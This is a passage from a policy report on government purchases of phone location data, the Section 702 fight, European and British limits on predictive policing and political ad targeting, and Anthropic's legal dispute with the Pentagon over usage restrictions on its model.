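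This protection does not cover bank records. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in dissent that card payments can also reveal which political and religious groups people support and which clinics they visit. *Miller* would still apply if an official wanted to know about Nora Vance's monthly ten-dollar payment to the tenants' association.

### Whether buying is a search

In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government ordered a company to hand over records, so the Court had no reason to decide what happens when a company sells them to the government instead.

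The government's best argument is that buying data forces nobody to hand it over. A broker collects data for its own commercial reasons and sells it to many customers, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't regulate private sales. The *Chatrie* majority wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", and a buyer makes no demand. The Court has also let police search trash left at the curb, the precedent behind Senator Tom Cotton's comparison. If any retailer can buy a record of someone's movements, it is hard to say the person could reasonably expect it to stay private.

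On the other side, the Court wrote in the same opinion that police conduct a search when they "acquire" the information, and elsewhere when they "access" it. The Court was worried about what the records reveal, which is the same when an agency buys them. It also wrote that people who use their phones in ordinary ways aren't sharing private information to be "freely passed on to the government". Its examples of ordinary apps include maps and weather, which are among the brokers' sources. If buying the records didn't count as a search, police could avoid both rulings whenever they had the money and a willing seller.

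The privacy argument seems stronger, but a challenger could still lose. The Court protected Location History partly because people use it as a personal journal, for example to remember a restaurant. Hardly anyone looks back at the location records that a coupon app sells. Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, treated the records as Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit and delete them and Google had promised to guard them against unauthorized disclosure. An app's terms may include no such promise. Only five justices joined the majority opinion, so losing one could matter.

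According to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, ICE relied on a weaker distinction in an internal legal memo, arguing that purchased location data differ from the data in *Carpenter* because they carry an advertising ID instead of a name or phone number. But the first batch of data in *Chatrie* had no names either, and the Court still treated obtaining it as part of the search.

Resch, writing after *Chatrie*, found no court that had directly decided whether the government may buy phone location data without a warrant. In November, Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) called the purchases entirely legal, but it would be more accurate to say that no court is known to have forbidden them.

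Secrecy keeps most such cases from reaching a judge, so Resch advises defense lawyers to ask prosecutors about products such as Locate X and Webloc by name, and to request contracts and search logs. Prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favors the defendant. This could include a purchased record placing the defendant's phone miles from the crime, though the police would first have to tell prosecutors they had it.

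If courts treated police purchases of data as searches, the hardest task for police would be searching an area for unknown suspects. The UNC School of Government notes that it is still unclear whether a geofence warrant can be valid, and in 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi described such warrants as categorically prohibited. In those states, a warrant requirement could amount to a ban on searching purchased data by area.

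### Bills to require a warrant

Congress could settle the matter without waiting for a court case. A 1986 law generally bars phone companies and email providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover data brokers, which barely existed at the time. A company that can't sell records directly to an agency can therefore sell them to a broker, which sells them to the agency. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for surveillance reform, says this launders the data through a middleman.

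The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop police and intelligence agencies from paying brokers for records of this kind. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data. The bill would indeed restrict only sales to agencies. It also wouldn't cover lists that officials get for free, such as Canary Mission's, because it applies only to purchases.

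In March 2026, members of both parties introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require a warrant for such purchases, among other surveillance reforms. Congress has not passed it either.

The bills would hinder investigators most early in a case, as in the search for border tunnels, when they often don't yet have probable cause for a warrant. Supporters think the purpose of requiring a warrant is to prevent searches without probable cause.

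In 2025, Montana became the first state to bar state and local officials from buying sensitive data, including precise phone locations, to avoid the warrant or other court process they would otherwise need. The law doesn't bind federal agencies, so ICE could still buy the locations of phones in Montana.

### The fight over Section 702

The purchase bills have become tied to a different surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search for it without a warrant.

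Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, so reformers can attach a ban on warrantless data purchases to a renewal bill that the administration badly wants, even though Section 702 itself doesn't concern buying data. In April 2026, the House voted 235 to 191 to extend the law until 2029. A summary of the bill in Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* lists no warrant requirement among its changes. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, and the law lapsed on June 12.

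Collection under Section 702 of FISA continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and that the surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March. Companies must therefore keep complying until about March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need an order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

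The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Opponents of a warrant rule argue that agencies need no further permission to read data they already hold lawfully. *Section 702*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to the FBI getting a suspect's tax return from the tax authorities. An agency could make the same argument about data it had bought, which is one reason a warrant rule limited to Section 702 searches would leave the data-broker loophole open.

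The FBI appears to have become more restrained, according to official figures. It searched for Americans' data 119,383 times in 2022, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025. The government called the latest increase slight, although it was about a third. The counts may be too low. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, testified to Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all its searches. Later in the year, news reports described a secret court ruling that criticized agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging a search (Homeland Security Newswire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*).

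As of early December 2026, Congress had neither renewed Section 702 nor restricted government purchases of personal data. Supporters of renewal, including senior Democrats Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to act before January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Warner said renewal could pass this year only as part of a larger bill, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported pressure to use the annual defense bill. On November 12, more than two dozen civil-liberties groups urged congressional leaders not to attach the renewal to such a bill. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they argued that AI had made reform more urgent by making it cheaper to compile and analyze Americans' data.

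On December 3, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step toward a package that would fund the government and might include the defense bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, reported that negotiators had not yet released a text. According to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026), some lawmakers feared that the defense bill could fail for the first time in decades because of disputes over its cost and the war with Iran.

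The prospects for a purchase ban depend heavily on what happens to Section 702 this month. If Congress renews it before January, reformers lose their deadline. If not, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the court's approval runs out, and Himes himself expects Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden says in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he has never felt so close to real reform. Eighty groups have asked the Democrats to ban government use of data brokers as well. But Himes is due to lead the House Intelligence Committee, and President Trump could veto a bill he disliked. According to Goitein, the deadline could also be extended, because an application for a new approval would keep the old one in force until the court ruled.

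### The intelligence agencies' own rules

Until Congress acts, the intelligence agencies follow a framework that the director of national intelligence issued in 2024 and amended in 2025. It directs agencies to record why they need sensitive commercial data and where it came from, and to limit who can use it. This adds a check between buying the data and searching it, but the agencies apply the check themselves and don't need a judge's approval. A director can also change the framework without asking Congress. The agencies give up very little under it, and it doesn't cover immigration agencies.

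Internal rules can fail, as they did at the Department of Homeland Security. Its inspector general found that a Customs and Border Protection employee had used purchased phone locations to track coworkers. Resch reports that the inspector general thought the department probably would not have discovered this, because it lacked oversight policies. The department did have search logs, which recorded more than 55,000 queries by the agency over two fiscal years.

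### Orders against brokers and fines for carriers

In December 2024, the FTC filed a complaint against two data sellers, Gravy Analytics and Venntel. The agency said the companies claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. The resulting order restricts data about sensitive places, including medical facilities, religious organizations and shelters. But it makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it does least to limit sales to government agencies, which are the most relevant to this report.

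Some orders are stricter. InMarket, which sorted people into groups such as "Christian church goers", may no longer sell or license any location data. The order against Mobilewalla bars it from collecting data in ad auctions for any purpose except bidding. This restricts an early step in the supply chain, but only for Mobilewalla. The FTC relies on a general ban on unfair business practices and has to pursue brokers one at a time. A new broker can still join the auctions and collect data as Mobilewalla did.

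Phone carriers have a more specific duty to protect their customers' locations. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates them, fined the largest American carriers nearly $200 million for letting location data reach other companies without customers' consent. The carriers argued that the agency had violated their right to a jury trial by imposing the fines itself. Appeals courts split, and the dispute over how the government may punish carriers went to the Supreme Court in 2026. The case could not have stopped sales by weather apps or the brokers that buy from them, because they are not phone carriers.

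### Deletion in California and consent in Europe

California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, requires data brokers to register with the state and lets residents ask all of them to delete their data with a single request. Residents have been able to send these requests since January 2026. Brokers had to start processing them that August and must check for new ones every 45 days. The first penalties came in 2024, when two companies agreed to pay about $35,000 each for failing to register, so they don't show whether brokers comply with deletion requests.

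The act applies to data that brokers store and resell. It doesn't stop an app from collecting a user's location, and it can't retrieve copies that an agency has already bought. People must also request deletion. If Nora lived in California and deleted her records, location data from the other eleven phones in the church basement would still reveal the tenants' meetings. Investigators would lose the records of people who opted out, which might include some careful criminals as well as people who simply value their privacy.

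European law applies even before personal data is sold. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data at all, including to send someone's location to bidders in an ad auction. In 2022, Belgium's regulator fined IAB Europe, the trade association behind the industry's main system for recording consent, €250,000. The European Union's top court ruled in 2024 that the code storing a user's choices can be personal data, and that the association can share responsibility for how companies handle it.

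If regulators enforced these rules fully, much of the data would never reach a broker, and European police and intelligence agencies would have less to buy. But the auctions have continued, and Martin Gundersen's location still reached Venntel two years after the regulation took effect. He traced it using a right that most Americans don't have.

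## Limits on prediction, targeting and the use of AI models

Privacy laws limit which records police and campaigns can get. Other rules limit how they can use the records they have, including whom police can score and whom campaigns can target. Some rules also limit what a government can ask an AI model to do.

### Europe's ban on scoring likely offenders

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

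The ban's scope depends largely on the word "solely", and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission's guidelines interpret it. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. They can't avoid the ban by adding a token factor, because the guidelines require any other factor to be real, substantial and meaningful. Systems outside the ban still count as high-risk and need safeguards such as human oversight.

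The ban does not cover forecasts about places that don't profile individuals, predictions of administrative offenses, or systems used exclusively for national security. It can cover private companies that do police work or have a legal duty to screen people for crime, such as banks checking customers for money laundering.

The ban in Article 5(1)(d) does more to prevent unfounded suspicion than to protect political opponents. It would apply if police in a European city scored Nora Vance as a likely burglar because of her age, address and friends. If a witness had seen her car outside a burgled house, an officer could use software to help assess whether she was involved. The ban would not cover a score for how likely she was to organize a rent strike, because that score would not predict a crime. Privacy law or another part of the Act might cover it.

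The guidelines aren't binding, and there is little evidence yet of how the ban has changed policing. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a Dutch algorithm called OxRec, which probation officers used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the probation service to fix it or stop using it. The investigation also found breaches of privacy law, so the case is better evidence that outside scrutiny works than that the AI Act does.

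### Germany's limits on combining police records

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to analyze their stored records together. Hesse's police were already using a Palantir system, but Hamburg's police had not yet started using such software.

The court accepted that police may combine records, but it treated the analysis as a separate intrusion from the original collection. Software can find connections that no single record contains, and it can draw in witnesses and bystanders who gave police their details for another reason. The court therefore required stronger grounds for more intrusive analysis. To search many kinds of data with powerful methods, police need specific facts pointing to a danger to something as important as a person's life or freedom. Weaker grounds can be enough if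 the law tightly restricts the data and methods.

The court struck down Hamburg's law immediately and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. Hesse did so and kept the software. More states adopted the technology after the 2023 ruling. Bavaria passed a law allowing similar analysis in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, a German legal group, has challenged Bavaria's law in the same court. The ruling changed legislation, but to find out whether it changed police work, researchers would need counts of searches before and after it, along with the grounds officers gave for them.

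### Santa Cruz and Los Angeles

Santa Cruz, California, was one of the first cities to use PredPol, and in June 2020 it became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The ordinance lets the city council make an exception for technology that peer-reviewed research supports and that won't perpetuate bias. The police chief had already suspended PredPol in 2017, so the ban mainly makes it harder for a later chief to bring such software back.

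Los Angeles dropped PredPol the same year but did not ban predictive policing. Its police then adopted a strategy called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which still uses crime data to choose locations. A future chief could buy new forecasting software without a change in the law. Neither city's decision binds federal agencies.

### Britain's expansion

Britain is moving in the other direction. The UK government's August 2025 press release *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a competition to build an interactive crime map covering England and Wales by 2030. The government provided an initial £4 million and wanted prototypes by April 2026. The map is supposed to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". Because it would forecast crime in places based partly on data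 about people, it would be hard to classify under the EU's rules, which don't apply in Britain.

The government is also setting up a National Centre for AI in Policing, known as Police.AI. According to *Police.AI*, a commentary from the London defense and security think tank RUSI, the centre has a budget of £125 million and will help police buy technology centrally. Central buying could give small forces access to expert testing, but it could also spread one faulty model across all 43 territorial forces in England and Wales.

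Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, has said that police are evaluating around 100 AI projects. Statewatch quotes him as saying that the new center must test tools "with rigorous evaluation, and then spread them like wildfire". Marsh was previously chief constable of Avon and Somerset, the force that published contradictory accuracy figures for its models. Statewatch also cites research that found at least 27 AI tools in active use, and 27 more in trials, by police and other criminal-justice agencies in England and Wales, where no law deals specifically with police use of AI.

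*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, August 2026) gives some idea of which police uses of AI people might accept. The study brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics for a day. In mixed groups, the participants rated 13 uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk, focusing on racial bias, though not every group rated every use.

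| Use of AI | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring people's risk of reoffending | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Analyzing public posts for community opinion | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The participants objected to any scoring of people's risk of reoffending. They would accept hotspot maps under certain conditions, but worried about reliance on arrest data and about treating more arrests as a goal in itself. Some suggested asking what would help a person avoid reoffending instead of asking who will reoffend.

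Most groups considered analysis of public posts low-risk because it would only inform police about general opinion. But software that summarizes what a neighborhood thinks of the police has to collect the posts first, and an officer could search the same posts for the names of critics. The organizers asked about racial bias, so the ratings are weaker evidence of what people would think about political misuse. Most participants also came through the networks of a police program on race, and Jorgensen and colleagues don't claim that the sample represents the public.

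### Political ads disappear from European platforms

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, limits microtargeting. Advertisers can use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected the data directly from the person, with explicit consent to use it for political advertising. The regulation bans all profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Ads must carry a label showing who paid for them and whether they were targeted.

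In Europe, these rules would stop Nora's mayor from using a broker's phone records to aim political ads at the other eleven members of her group. Google announced in 2024 that it would stop running political ads in the EU rather than sell them under the new rules. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable.

The regulation therefore had a large and rapid effect, but not quite the one lawmakers wanted, because campaigns lost untargeted ads on these platforms as well as targeted ones. This may hurt a new party or a small charity more than a famous politician, who can reach millions of followers without paying. The rules also don't cover unpaid posts, so the platforms still decide how many people see a politician's message. Since tailoring adds little to persuasion in most experiments, removing it probably reduces a campaign's influence less than losing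 access to the platform's audience would.

### Anthropic's two conditions

AI suppliers can also limit how their models are used. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed, mostly from undisputed facts.

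American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited those two uses. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

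Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused two days later, noting that the Pentagon was threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

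On the day of the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The Pentagon formally designated the company under two laws on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract negotiations, saying "I think we are very close here."

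### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on the first. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair process. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery.

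On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind it covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, even if it was done with good intentions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over a contract term rather than the company's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

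The government needed only one of the designations to survive. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, although the appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the whole federal government (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

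### Who decides what a model may do

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should determine how the military uses its tools. After the appeals ruling, Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that commanders face uncertainty if the maker of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government or refuse to do business with it.

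The government's argument is serious, including for anyone worried about concentrated power. Voters can't remove Anthropic's managers, and a company that could veto military operations would itself hold a good deal of power. But the argument is weaker for domestic surveillance than for a battlefield, because the law permits so much of it. Agencies can buy Americans' location records without a warrant, and a contract allowing any lawful use would let them analyze those records with AI. Congress could remove much of the disagreement by changing the law. The argument is also a better reason to choose another supplier than to punish Anthropic, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose.

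Anthropic's restrictions would also have been hard to enforce. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they were purely contractual. The company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model after delivering it, so it might never have learned of a violation. A model trained to refuse prohibited requests wouldn't depend on the customer's honesty, but the appeals court treated such training as a reason to exclude the company. Other suppliers now have a reason to avoid building in restrictions the Pentagon dislikes.

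The Pentagon also had alternatives. By late February, it had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI and was close to one with Google, according to Common Dreams. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for limits similar to Anthropic's (Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026)). OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal allowed lawful uses and relied on existing law and technical safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to staff. After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased personal data.

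OpenAI's added wording is close to what Anthropic wanted on surveillance. If it is in force, that suggests the Pentagon could accept such a limit from a supplier it trusted more. But the word "intentional" leaves room for disagreement, and outsiders can't check how the Pentagon uses a model on classified networks. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the Pentagon would be permitted to do, so it isn't evidence that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal prevented any.

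### Audits, registers, notice and separate databases

Independent audits have the best record of changing what police do. Los Angeles ended its list of supposed violent offenders after the city's inspector general examined the list. Jorgensen and colleagues report that Essex Police in England paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study the force had commissioned found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people. In each case, auditors had access to the system, and someone with the authority to stop it was willing to act. But three years after its inspector general made a recommendation on purchased location data, the Department of Homeland Security had still not carried it out.

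Speakers at the National Academies workshop discussed using federal money as leverage, in addition to the FDA-style agency that Jens Ludwig proposed. Law professor Andrew Ferguson suggested that funding for experiments should come with conditions on errors and racial harm. This could give the federal government influence over thousands of local departments without a new regulator, but it would depend on an administration willing to enforce the conditions. Most audits test accuracy and bias, so they would miss political misuse unless the auditors also read search logs.

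Public registers have achieved much less. Britain has a standard form for public bodies to explain how and why they use an algorithm, but police don't have to complete it. As of 2025, police forces had published only two, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. The government now plans a national register of police AI. Statewatch reports that forces won't have to complete this either, and that they may be able to leave out information to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security. A register could still help people who know what to ask for, such as reporters requesting a model's error rates, but people couldn't use it to find out whether a model had scored them.

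Notifying people of police predictions about them would help them challenge errors. Andrea Headley, a public-policy researcher, told the National Academies workshop that people currently have no legal mechanism for correcting errors in police predictions or challenging them. The best evidence that notice helps comes from Pasco County, Florida, where people learned about the sheriff's list because deputies kept coming to their homes. Residents sued, and in 2024 the sheriff's office settled and admitted violating their constitutional rights. Police can reasonably object that immediate notice would warn a suspect. For wiretaps, American law addresses this problem by generally requiring the government to notify the people it targeted after the surveillance ends.

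Keeping databases separate is the most direct way to prevent data fusion. Some evidence suggests that it limits searches, since staff at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) rarely received permission to search its separate database of Americans' phone locations. But separation has drawbacks, as Bristol found when its child-exploitation models lost their school and family records. A compromise would be to let a social worker see that a child was missing school without letting a police officer search the same records for suspects. Someone would have to approve exceptions, and a judge would be a stronger check than the DIA's internal approvals because an agency's leaders can't replace a judge who refuses.
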